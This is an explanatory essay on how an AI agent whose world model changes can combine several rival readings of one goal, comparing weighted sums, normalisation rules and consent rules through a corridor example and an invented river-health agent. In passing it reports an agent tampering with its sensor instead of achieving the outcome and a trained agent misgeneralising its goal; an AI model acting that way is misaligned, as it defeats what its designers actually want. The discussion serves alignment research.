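# Combining rival readings of one goal by common scale, bargaining or parliament

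## How one goal comes to have several readings

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal refers to things that its current model of the world no longer contains, or no longer treats as a single thing. Before the agent can act on the goal again, it has to translate the goal into the terms of that model. Often several translations fit the old goal equally well but recommend different actions.

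A reading is one such candidate translation, written as a utility function over the new model. An agent with several readings can pick one and risk being wrong, or it can take only actions that are acceptable under all of them and risk never acting. It can also give every reading some influence by adding them up on a common scale, by modeling a bargain between them, or by leaving the decision to an imagined parliament whose delegates argue and vote on behalf of the readings. Philosophers developed these three schemes for moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral theory is true. Very little published work applies them to translating goals, so anyone who wants to use them there has to transfer the results from work on moral uncertainty.

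### Goals and the models they refer to

A world model lists the states the world can be in, the probability that each action will move the world from one state to another, and the observations the agent can expect in each state. A utility function gives every state a number, with higher numbers for better states. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with fixed probabilities. Standard decision theory values a lottery at its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The utility function takes the model's states as its inputs, so if the agent replaces the model, the function no longer has valid inputs.

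De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the task of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. In the classical model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal is defined in terms of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model, that model may not contain atoms as basic objects, and the goal then no longer refers to anything in it. De Blanc considers defining the goal over the agent's sensor readings instead, since those remain available under any theory. He rejects this because the people who build an agent care about what happens in the world, and sensor readings are only a proxy for that. The agent may find it easier to tamper with the sensor than to produce the outcome they want.

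Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, also wanted goals about the world itself, but faced a different version of the translation problem. His agent learns its model from experience, so the designer has to write the goal before the model exists, as a description that the agent later matches to structures in the model. In his example, the environment has three true-or-false variables, the agent can see two of them, and the goal refers to the third. If the learned model has exactly one hidden variable, the description matches it. But Hibbard points out that a learned model might contain no hidden variable, or several, in which case the description would match nothing or more than one variable. He expects designers of real agents to write descriptions flexible enough to avoid this, and mentions a goal that is satisfied when John Smith is healthy. But if the model describes John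 Smith as cells and proteins, there is still plenty of room to dispute which of their states count as health.

A crisis can arise without a scientific revolution. *Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) treats it as one case of a more ordinary difficulty. An agent smaller than its world has to use coarse models, with terms such as tables and chairs, as well as fine ones, and the two do not match perfectly.

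### De Blanc's corridor

De Blanc proposed a procedure that makes the translation automatically for models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor signal whose probabilities depend on the current state. For each action *x*, a matrix Tˣ gives the transition probabilities, and a single matrix A gives the signal probabilities. The old and new models (subscripts 0 and 1) may have different numbers of states, but they share the same actions and signals because those belong to the agent's body.

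The translation is a stochastic map φ from the new model to the old. It gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, and the new state's utility is the average of the old utilities under that distribution. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled, and to be close to one-to-one when the models nearly match. To score a candidate φ, he adds a second map from the old model to the new, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and checks how well each model's predictions can be reproduced using the other. Translating a new state into the old model with φ, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the prediction back with φ⁻¹ should give the same result as predicting directly in the new model. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and the two models should also agree about sensor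 signals.

The measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q). It is zero when the distributions p and q are identical, and it grows as q gives low probability to things that p makes common. The best pair of maps minimises the total, with D summed over the columns of each matrix:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, which makes the matrices incompatible. The version above follows his verbal description.) This total does not include the goal. De Blanc chooses the map by how well it predicts and applies the utility function afterwards, so two maps that predict equally well count as equally good even if they send the agent to different places.

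His test case is a corridor. The agent believes that it stands in a corridor of four cells, it can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc thinks the agent should plainly go to the new right end, though he allows that someone might, at a stretch, argue for the cell one step short of it, since the corridor is longer than expected. His program looked for good maps by hill-climbing, which means starting from random numbers and making small changes as long as the score improves. The best map from ten runs, with each column showing how a new cell divides among the old ones, was this:

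| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the goal is at the old right end, the bottom row gives the translated utilities, which are 1 for the new right end and 0 everywhere else, as intuition suggests.

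The right end is an easy goal, though, because the agent's sensors mark it in both models. If the goal had been to stand in the old third cell, the third row would give the new cells utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. Averaging the utilities from two definite maps, with about half the weight on each, gives de Blanc's numbers. One map sends the new middle cell to old cell 3, so the new third and fourth cells both satisfy the goal. The other sends it to old cell 2, so only the new fourth cell does.

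So a single map can already contain an average of readings, and the average behaves differently from each of them. If the agent must choose between the middle cell for certain and a coin toss between the fourth cell and the left end, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5, and the agent only slightly prefers it. The middle cell is worth 1 on the first definite map, so the agent should certainly take it, but 0 on the second, so there the agent should certainly toss. The half-and-half weights came from a fit to predictions, not from an estimate of what the designer had in mind. A designer who had simply counted three cells from the left wall would want the agent in the middle cell, but the agent goes to the fourth under the averaged map.

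### Why several translations fit equally well

The nearly even split comes from a symmetry. Reversing both corridors end to end and swapping left with right in the moves and signals leaves both models unchanged. De Blanc's total sums over both actions and all the signals, so any pair of maps scores the same as its mirror image. The mirror image of "the middle cell was old cell 3" is "the middle cell was old cell 2", so a score based only on structure cannot separate them. There is a case for each, because the new middle cell is two steps from the left end, as old cell 3 was, and two steps from the right end, as old cell 2 was.

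The search can add to the ambiguity. De Blanc reports that the hill-climbing ended in several local optima, maps that no small change would improve. For a corridor, one can run the program ten times and keep the best result. He warns that the method is not computationally tractable for large models. With those, an agent might have to use whichever optimum it happened to reach.

Rival readings probably arise more often because two goals were correlated in past experience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. "Get the coin" and "go to that spot" had earned the same rewards throughout training. Nobody had replaced the agent's model. The agent acted on a single reading, the wrong one, and nothing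 suggests that it weighed the two against each other.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this situation exactly. Its example is a mouse in a maze whose cheese is usually in the top-left corner. A maze is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the substitute goal ("go to the corner") is also best for the true one ("go to the cheese"). Training on such mazes never penalises a mouse for heading to the corner. The paper proves that even if training includes some distinguishing mazes, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can still pass as good enough when their share is no larger than the error that training tolerates, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The proposed remedy is to find the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best policy and train on those, which made agents more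 robust in the paper's experiments. But this requires a reliable signal in favour of the true goal in those mazes. An agent in an ontological crisis usually has no such signal, because nobody has yet told it which reading to follow when the two conflict.

More data of the same kind may never settle which goal a person is pursuing. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how to infer what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. Even an observer who knew a person's entire policy, meaning what they would do in every state, would typically find several reward functions consistent with it. Skalse and Abate expect this ambiguity to be irreducible, though they cite earlier work showing that observations from several different environments can narrow it. Some of it is harmless, since two different functions may still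 lead to the same actions everywhere. It causes problems when functions that have led to the same actions in every situation so far lead to different ones in the next.

### The river agent

A small invented example has this structure and can be checked by hand. An agent's job is to keep a river "healthy". Its old model treated health as a single quantity. In all past records, water clarity and fish numbers rose and fell together, one point of clarity to every ten fish, so whoever wrote the goal never had to say which of the two they meant. The new model separates them and predicts, for instance, that a filter will clear the water but also remove the food the fish live on, while extra fish will stir up the riverbed. The table shows the change each action would cause, compared with doing nothing.

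| Action | Clarity (points) | Fish |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Filter the water | +10 | −40 |
| Stock fish | −4 | +100 |
| Plant reeds | +6 | +60 |
| Build a dam | −4 | −1000 |

The dam is an option only where stated. On one reading, a healthy river is a clear one, and the first column gives the utilities. On the other, it is a river full of fish, and the second column gives them. The agent should filter on the first reading, which loses 40 fish, and stock on the second, which loses 4 points of clarity. Planting reeds is second best on both.

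Health could also mean *w* × clarity + (1 − *w*) × fish/10, for any weight *w* between 0 and 1. Wherever there were ten fish to a point of clarity, this formula gives the same value for every *w*, so the records fit all of these blends exactly. Setting *w* to 1 gives the clarity reading, and setting it to 0 gives the fish reading.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when a concept is sure to carry over from one model to another. They consider two agents who predict the same observations but explain them with different hidden variables. The first agent can be certain that its variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever the second agent uses to explain the correlations, if and only if two conditions hold. The first agent's variable must account for all the correlation between separate observations, and each observation alone must be enough to determine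 its value. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions, because measuring any one region reveals it, and once it is known the regions carry almost no further information about one another.

The river's health passed the same test on the old records, since either the clarity or the fish count alone determined it exactly. But the theorem also requires both models to make the same predictions, and the new river model allows clear water with fewer fish, which the old one ruled out. The fish count then no longer determines the clarity, and the guarantee stops applying just when the agent gains the options on which its readings disagree.

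Wentworth and Lorell also give reasons to think such splits are not the norm. Infants learn words from a handful of examples, and different neural networks seem to arrive at similar internal concepts. Both would be strange if every concept had many equally good translations. This is fair evidence about familiar conditions, but it comes from minds that learned from much the same world, and the problem in the river example arises with actions nobody has tried.

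The agent's credence in a reading is the probability it gives to that reading being the one that was meant. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two readings after seeing some data are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two readings. Each past judgement that the river was healthy is equally probable under the clarity reading and the fish reading, so the ratio is 1 and the records don't change the odds. If the agent favours one reading, it must do so on other grounds, such as knowledge of who wrote the goal and why. In the river example, each reading has a credence of one half unless stated otherwise.

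### Consent, paralysis and units

The most cautious way to act on both readings is to take an action only if it is better than doing nothing under at least one reading and worse under neither. Economists would call such an action a Pareto improvement on doing nothing, if we treat each reading as a party.

Planting reeds qualifies, with gains of 6 and 60. But if reeds will not grow there, the filter fails because it scores −40 on the fish reading, and stocking fails because it scores −4 on the clarity reading. The agent then does nothing for as long as the choice stays the same, even though each action is very good on one reading and only moderately bad on the other. Paralysis is this kind of inaction, which occurs when every available action scores below zero on at least one reading.

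Economic theory has a similar rule. Truman Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) replaces completeness, the assumption that a person can rank any two options, with inertia, the assumption that a person accepts an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo. Bewley was describing people who are unsure of probabilities, while the river agent is unsure of its goal, but the resulting behavior is much the same.

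The rule would never build the dam, and it never does damage by the standard of any reading on the list. Including the blends doesn't make it stricter, since an action that loses on neither clarity nor fish cannot lose on a weighted average of the two. But the rule blocks more actions as the number of readings that differ in substance grows. If each of ten readings had an independent one-in-two chance of approving an action, all ten would approve about one action in a thousand. Real readings agreed about the past and probably share more than that, so this figure overstates the problem, but adding readings would still tend to block more actions. The zeros in the table can also mislead, because they only mark doing nothing as the point of comparison. A river that is slowly silting up would have the same zeros while getting worse on both readings every year.

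Neither the filter nor stocking passes the test of consent, but a fair coin toss between them has an expected change of +3 points of clarity and +30 fish, which is an expected gain on both readings. Wentworth and Lorell make the general point in *Why Not Subagents?*, where two people who veto each other's choice of pizza can both expect to do better by signing a randomised contract in advance. The river agent is therefore stuck only if it judges its actions one at a time. It is harder to say whether the agent should accept a gamble that will leave one reading worse off once the coin lands, and this question comes up again with each scheme for combining readings.

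A utility function has no natural unit and no natural zero, which makes it hard to justify simply adding the two columns together. Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, states the standard result that if U represents someone's preferences over lotteries, then so does V = αU + β for any positive α and any β, and no other function does. Multiplying every utility by α and adding β does the same to every expected utility, so the order of the lotteries doesn't change. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, conclude that a value such as 4.3 has no meaning on its own beyond the preferences it helps to represent.

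This freedom does no harm within one reading. The fish reading ranks the actions in the same order whether the agent counts fish singly or in hundreds. The consent rule is equally safe, because it depends only on whether an action ranks above or below doing nothing. But when the agent sums scores across readings, changing only the unit can change which action it chooses. If it counts fish singly, the filter scores 10 − 40 = −30 and stocking scores −4 + 100 = 96, so it chooses stocking. If it counts them in hundreds, the filter scores 10 − 0.4 = 9.6 and stocking scores −4 + 1 = −3, so it chooses the filter.

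## Adding the readings up on a common scale

The most direct way to let every reading count is to score an action on each reading, multiply each score by the credence in that reading, and add. For readings u₁ to uₘ with credences p₁ to pₘ, the total for an action *a* is

V(a) = Σᵢ pᵢ uᵢ(a)

and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Writers on moral uncertainty call this rule maximising expected choiceworthiness, where the choiceworthiness of an option is the strength of the reasons for it according to one moral theory. If the river agent counts fish singly and has no dam to consider, planting reeds comes to 6 + 60 = 66, short of the 96 for stocking fish, so it stocks. (The equal credences halve every total without changing the order, so the sums in this section leave them out.) Counting in hundreds, as before, sends it to the filter instead. Anyone who wants to add has to explain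 both why adding is right and where the units come from.

### The case for adding

In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018), MacAskill and Ord defend the rule whenever an agent can compare theories. They note that people had often treated it as the default without much argument.

One argument is that an agent should be able to hedge. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes Susan, who is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her options are each fine on one view and extremely wrong on the other. The third is slightly wrong on both. Susan is certain that the third option is not the best one, yet it seems to be what a careful person would choose. Planting reeds is the same kind of option in the river example, since it is second best on both readings. An agent that only took actions that were best on some reading would never plant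 them.

The other main argument is that uncertainty about values should be treated like any other uncertainty. Someone who has not worked out the thousandth digit of π should pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is a 7, even though the answer is a necessary truth. MacAskill and colleagues also imagine a diner who is sure that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether a chicken is one. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what it takes to be a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different decision rules, she might have to find out which kind she had before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

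This argument applies well to readings of a goal, because what the river agent's designer meant by "healthy" is at least partly a fact about the designer, and nobody has a special decision theory for such facts. The argument is weaker if the designer never had either reading in mind, because it is then less clear what the agent's credences are about.

There is also a mathematical reason to take weighted sums seriously. Stuart Armstrong points out, in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018), that every choice which leaves no Pareto improvement available is, ties aside, the choice that maximises some weighted sum. The river example shows what this means. Write the total as clarity + fish/*k*, where *k* is the number of fish that count for as much as one point of clarity. Reeds beat stocking when *k* is above 4, and they beat the filter when *k* is below 25. So the agent stocks fish at any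 rate below 4, plants reeds between 4 and 25, and filters above 25. Counting fish singly amounts to setting *k* at 1, and counting them in hundreds sets it at 100. An agent that never wastes an opportunity behaves as if it had picked some value of *k*, whether or not anyone thought about it. (Nash bargaining also arrives at such a choice, but it needs no common unit to get there.)

### Five rules for setting the units

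A normalisation rescales each utility function so that the agent can add it to the others. The simplest kind divides each function by a measure *s* of how widely its own values are spread:

V(a) = Σᵢ pᵢ uᵢ(a) / s(uᵢ)

Switching from single fish to hundreds now divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so the choice of unit no longer matters. Moving the zero point adds the same amount to every action's total, so it doesn't change how the actions rank. The table gives five candidates for *s* and their values for the river without the dam, where ū is the average of *u* over the available actions.

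| Normalisation | Divide by | Clarity | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | max u − min u | 14 | 140 |
| Max-mean | max u − ū | 7 | 70 |
| Mean-min | ū − min u | 7 | 70 |
| Variance | square root of the average of (u(a) − ū)² | 5.39 | 53.9 |
| Mean absolute difference | average gap between u(a) and u(b), over all pairs of actions | 8 | 80 |

Variance normalisation divides each function by its standard deviation, the square root of its variance, so that every rescaled function has a variance of 1. If a function gives every action the same value, all five rules leave it unchanged, because rescaling it would mean dividing by zero and it could not affect the choice anyway.

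Range normalisation has the longest history. In *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), Dhillon and Mertens proved that only one rule for combining different people's preferences over lotteries meets weakened versions of the economist Kenneth Arrow's fairness conditions. The rule is to rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, then add them. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed much the same rule for moral theories, by analogy with giving every voter one vote. Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli objected that it was arbitrary, and mentioned mean-min and max-mean as rules that look just as fair.

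In the river example without the dam, the dispute over how to measure spread doesn't affect the choice. If the agent counts fish in tens, the two columns of utilities contain the same four numbers (10, 6, 0 and −4) in a different order, so any measure of spread makes ten fish equal to one point. Reeds score highest under both methods. Range normalisation gives them 6/14 + 60/140 = 0.86, compared with 0.43 each for the filter and stocking, and variance normalisation gives them 2.23, compared with 1.11 each for the other two.

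### Equal say

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) propose choosing among these rules by a principle of equal say, under which theories with equal credence should have equal influence over what the agent does. They tentatively conclude that variance normalisation satisfies this principle best.

A top-heavy theory rates most options about equally good and a few as terrible. Its mirror image, a bottom-heavy theory, rates most options about equally bad and a few as excellent. Giving the two equal say seems to require putting them on the same scale. But a top-heavy theory has a small gap between its maximum and its mean, so max-mean normalisation stretches it and gives it more influence than its mirror image. Mean-min normalisation gives the bottom-heavy theory more influence instead. This objection to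 both rules looks decisive unless there is some reason to treat rare disasters differently from rare triumphs.

Range normalisation treats mirror images alike, but it has trouble with two other types of theory. A bipolar theory puts almost every option into one of two classes, as a strict ban on violating rights does. An outlier theory rates most options about the same but a few as extremely good or extremely bad. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine someone with 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad, on the first theory, as the whole distance from worst to best on the second. She should therefore tell the truth, and they calculate that she should still do so with a credence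 of only 0.000001% in the ban. A hundred-millionth of twenty billion lives is two hundred lives, which is more than the lie is likely to save.

Suppose a bipolar theory scores half of a hundred options 0 and the other half 1, while an outlier theory scores one option 0, one option 1 and the rest 0.5. Their ranges are equal, but their standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.07. Variance normalisation therefore stretches the outlier theory's scores about seven times as much as the bipolar theory's. This gives the outlier theory more influence over the few choices where its scores differ substantially, to make up for how little they differ elsewhere.

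The article's formal argument measures say as a distance. A uniform function, which gives every option the same value, has no influence on any decision, so the influence of a theory should grow with its distance from the nearest uniform function. If there are *n* options, a function is a point in *n*-dimensional space, and the nearest uniform function gives every option the mean. The ordinary straight-line distance between them is

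√(Σₐ (u(a) − ū)²) = σ√n

where σ is the standard deviation. For the values −4 and 1, for instance, the mean is −1.5, the standard deviation is 2.5 and the distance is 2.5 × √2, or about 3.54. (The article's appendix equates the distance with σ and omits the √n. This does no harm when all the theories rate the same options, since the factor is the same for each.) Equal distances therefore mean equal variances.

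But this argument depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If distance is instead the largest single deviation, the argument supports range normalisation, and if it is the sum of the deviations, it supports a rule based on the average gap from the median. The paper acknowledges that straight-line distance is not obviously correct. The main reason to prefer it is mathematical taste, since it treats all directions in the space alike.

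Their other formal argument borrows from voting theory and gives a better idea of the value of equal say. Suppose the rest of the agent's theories add up to some total S for each option, and the agent knows nothing about S in advance. The agent now gives a small credence *p* to a further theory T, which prefers option *a* to option *b*. This reverses the choice between them only if S favoured *b* by less than about *p* times the gap T(a) − T(b). For small *p*, the probability of such a narrow margin is proportional to the gap. When the choice is reversed, the improvement by T's standard equals the gap. The expected improvement is therefore proportional to the gap squared, and the average squared gap over all pairs of options is twice the variance. Theories with equal variances thus get equal expected benefit from a little extra credence. If only the chance of changing the outcome matters,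 and not the size of the improvement, the expected benefit is proportional to the gap rather than its square, and the argument supports using mean absolute difference instead of variance.

This is a good argument about average influence over many decisions that the agent cannot foresee. It doesn't show that the theories have equal influence in any particular decision. It also assumes that the other theories' recommendations are unknown, but an agent with a short list of readings knows what each one recommends.

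### A dam that nobody wants

Suppose the river agent can now also build the dam, which costs 4 points of clarity and 1,000 fish. This is worse than doing nothing on both readings, and no sum with positive weights would ever choose it. Its presence changes the units all the same. Stocking fish already cost 4 points of clarity, so the clarity range stays at 14, but the fish range grows from 140 to 1,100. The standard deviation of clarity rises only from 5.39 to 5.57, while that of fish rises from 53.9 to 414.8. The resulting totals are:

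| Action | Range, no dam | Range, with dam | Variance, no dam | Variance, with dam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter the water | 0.43 | **0.68** | 1.11 | **1.70** |
| Stock fish | 0.43 | −0.19 | 1.11 | −0.48 |
| Plant reeds | **0.86** | 0.48 | **2.23** | 1.22 |
| Build the dam | | −1.19 | | −3.13 |

With the dam available, for example, the filter's total under range normalisation is 10/14 − 40/1,100 = 0.68 and the reeds' is 6/14 + 60/1,100 = 0.48. Range and variance normalisation both switch from the reeds to the filter, which kills 40 fish. One point of clarity now counts for about 79 fish under range normalisation and 74 under variance normalisation, and the filter wins whenever a point counts for more than 25. The other three rules also switch, at 33 fish per point (max-mean), 147 (mean-min) and 61 (mean absolute difference). Under range normalisation, even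 a dam that killed just over 250 fish would cause the switch.

So the fish reading loses influence because the dam is so bad for fish. In *Vive la Différence?*, Christian Tarsney gives a similar example with moral theories. Ten theories, held with equal credence, all rank the same option last out of ten. On five of the theories, that option is about ten times as far below the best as the second-worst option is. On the other five, it is about ten billion times as far below. Variance normalisation then gives the second five almost no influence on the choice among the nine reasonable options, merely because the theories disagree about how bad the worst option is.

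A better measure of spread would not fix this. All these rules lack what economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the choice between two options not depend on whether a third is available. Armstrong notes that no normalisation has this property if it avoids waste and does more than obey a single utility function. Normalisations that meet those two conditions are also open to misreporting, which matters if preferences are reported tactically. Dhillon and Mertens explain why independence fails. If rankings are the only evidence of how strongly someone prefers one option to another, that strength can be inferred only from how the two compare with other options. A rule that sets its units from the available options therefore has to respond when those options change.

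### One decision or all of them

The calculations so far used the narrow version of each rule, which normalises over the actions available in a single decision. The broad version fixes the units once, over all the decisions the agent might ever face.

Narrow rules can send an agent round in circles. The appendix to the article by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues has a short proof, with three options and three theories:

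| Option | Theory R (credence 0.4) | Theory S (credence 0.3) | Theory T (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, every narrow rule based on spread gives each theory's preferred option the same lead over the other, whatever the original gap. The option favoured by theories with more combined credence therefore wins. The agent picks B over A because theories R and T, with a combined credence of 0.7, favour B. It picks C over B because R and S, also with 0.7, favour C. It picks A over C because S and T, with 0.6, favour A.

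Narrow rules also don't account for how a decision can matter much more on one reading than on another. If the river agent had to choose only between the filter and the reeds, a difference of 4 points of clarity would count as much as a difference of 100 fish, and a credence of 51% in the clarity reading would be enough to select the filter.

The broad version avoids both problems, but it requires a probability that each option will turn up. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take these from the agent's fundamental prior, the probabilities it would assign before learning anything. If they used its current beliefs, the units would change as the agent learned, and it might choose an option knowing that it would regret the choice once the units had changed.

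The dam shows how much the choice then depends on the prior. The article's formula weights the gap between two options in proportion to the probability of each being available. Suppose the river's four other actions are always available and the dam is available with prior probability *r*. The sum of the squared gaps is 464 + 312*r* for clarity and 46,400 + 4,255,200*r* for fish. The number of fish per point of clarity is the square root of the ratio of the second sum to the first, and it reaches 25 when *r* is about 0.06. An agent will therefore choose the filter if its prior gives the dam more than about a 6% chance, and plant reeds if it gives the dam less. Its choice no longer changes when the dam becomes available, but it depends on a prior that nobody would know how to defend.

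This may be why the experts disagree. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer the broad version. They grant that it is harder to apply, but say they are looking for the correct standard, not a practical procedure. In their book with Bykvist, MacAskill and Ord tentatively favour the narrow version, partly because an agent can hardly know where an option stands among all conceivable options. MacAskill and colleagues also doubt that cycles of this kind expose an agent to exploitation. The practical objection to broad rules matters more for a machine that has to act on its units than for a theory of what would be correct.

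### Duplicates and irrelevant distinctions

Armstrong worked with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill on the search for a principled normalisation, and he judges that in a certain sense it failed, since no rule came out ahead in every respect. His comparison applies the rules to policies, which are complete plans for what to do in every situation, and checks three properties:

| Property | Range | Max-mean | Mean-min | Variance | Mean absolute difference |
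|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a function and its negative the same scale | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ignores duplicate policies | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ignores irrelevant distinctions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Duplicates are policies that have the same value on every utility function. Armstrong's companion post, *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, makes indifference to duplicates one of its axioms. An example in *Moral Uncertainty* shows how normalising by variance violates this axiom. One theory gives four options the values 18, 16, 6 and 0, and another gives them 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both sets have a variance of 54. If the last option turns out to be two options with no relevant difference between them, such as flicking a switch left or right, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the second theory loses influence. The book's remedy is to give each option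 a weight and divide that weight when the option splits. This works, provided the agent can tell a split option from a new one and already has weights for the options.

Irrelevant distinctions cause a subtler problem. Imagine an agent with two possible actions, worth 0 and 1 on some reading. The range is 1 and the variance is 0.25. Suppose the agent will first observe whether the light from a distant star is slightly redder or slightly bluer than expected, with equal probability, and that the colour doesn't matter on any reading. It now has four policies instead of two, because it can respond differently to each colour. Their expected values are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The range is still 1, but the variance has fallen to 0.125. If the star is visible only in situations that matter on one of the readings, the distinction shifts influence between the readings. Armstrong considers this a big worry,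 because it means the agent can't just set aside the variables that don't matter.

Range normalisation passes every test in the table, and Armstrong calls its formal properties surprisingly good for such a crude rule. He leans towards max-mean, because the distance from a random policy to the best one measures what an agent can achieve by trying. He sees no good reason for the worst possible outcome to affect the scale, and suspects that letting it do so opens the agent to extortion. A commenter on his post points out that an agent often cannot check every possible policy, and suggests that a variance-based rule would be the easiest to estimate from a sample. The range depends on the single best and worst policies, which a sample may easily miss.

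### Units from a shared past

All five rules get their units from the menu of options. Readings of a single goal can instead get their units from the past, because they all had to fit the same one. In the river agent's records, one point of clarity always went with ten fish, and the old goal gave each state of the river a single value for its health. If the agent rescales each reading to match the old values at two past states of different health, this fixes both the unit and the zero and puts the readings on a common scale.

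The total is then clarity + fish/10. Reeds score 6 + 6 = 12, the filter 10 − 4 = 6, stocking −4 + 10 = 6, and the dam −4 − 100 = −104. The agent plants reeds whether or not the dam is an option, since the records are the same either way. Armstrong's impossibility result does not apply, because the units come from outside the set of options.

Nobody seems to have published this proposal for translated goals, but philosophers have discussed close relatives of it. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarian theory that counts only humans with one that also counts animals, at half the value of a human. A world of 100 humans is worth 100 on both theories, and a world of 100 humans and 800 animals is worth 100 on the first and 500 on the second. The natural view is that both theories give humans the same value. Range normalisation scales down the second theory so that its 100 humans are worth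 only 20, which implies that anyone who comes to care about animals must care less about people. MacAskill and colleagues reject every account of how theories really compare that looks only at the spread of their values, and they reserve variance for theories that have no common measure. By that standard, an agent whose readings share a past should not use variance.

Shared cases do not always give a consistent unit, however. The book's example sets utilitarianism beside prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Here it does so by valuing a life at the square root of its length. The two theories agree that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one, so it is tempting to set the value of saving one person equal on both. For a person aged 16 who would live nine more years, the gain is 25 − 16 = 9 on the utilitarian theory and √25 − √16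 = 1 on the other, so one prioritarian unit is worth nine utilitarian ones. For a person aged 64, the gains are 9 and √73 − √64, or about 0.54, and one unit is worth nearly seventeen. (The book rounds 0.54 to 0.5 and gets eighteen.)

The river's records avoid this problem because one point of clarity corresponded to ten fish throughout. If it had corresponded to ten fish in murky water and five in clear water, the answer would have depended on which records the agent used. But then clarity and fish numbers could not both have matched the old goal's values exactly, so the agent would have had reason to revise at least one reading. How well the method works depends on how closely the readings fit the old goal's past values.

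A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed a similar method, which scales the theories so that one dollar has the same value on each. Armstrong objected that this considers only small changes near the present situation. The commenter then found a worse flaw. If a theory has diminishing returns, spending less on it raises the value of its next dollar. Holding that value constant means scaling the theory down, so the agent spends even less on it, and in the limit it spends nothing. The commenter still thought the approach might be sane for learning what someone values, though not for moral uncertainty. Units based on past records avoid this feedback between spending and scale because the agent's spending cannot change the records.

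Noisy records would leave the agent unsure of the rate, and the result of averaging over the possible rates can depend on which value it holds fixed. MacAskill and colleagues suggest treating a theory as a family of versions with the same structure but different stakes, and spreading credence over the family. Suppose the agent thinks a point is equally likely to be worth ten fish or one. If it holds the value of a point fixed, a fish is worth 0.1 or 1 point, which averages 0.55. A point is then worth fewer than two fish, so the agent stocks. If it holds the value of a fish fixed, a point is worth 10 fish or 1, which averages 5.5, so it plants reeds. The evidence is the same in both calculations, so the agent needs some other reason to hold one value fixed rather than the other.

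### When one reading dominates

A common scale also doesn't limit how far the readings diverge outside the shared cases. Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by the average welfare of the people in them, and total utilitarianism by the sum. The two are identical in a world with one person, so an agent that had only encountered such worlds would be fully justified in putting them on a common scale there. But as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out, the total theory would then determine the answer to almost every question about population in a world of billions, even if the agent thinks the average theory much more likely. If the scales agree instead on worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average theory determines almost everything.

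MacAskill and colleagues quote an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden that shows how strongly the total theory can outweigh the average theory. A policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If the two theories' units are set to match in a one-person world, an agent should adopt the policy unless its credence in the average theory is above 99.9999999916%, which leaves about one in twelve billion for the total theory. Armstrong adds a third theory, which multiplies average welfare by two to the power of the population. If its values are halved, it also matches the other two in a one-person world, but with ten thousand people it overwhelms them both.

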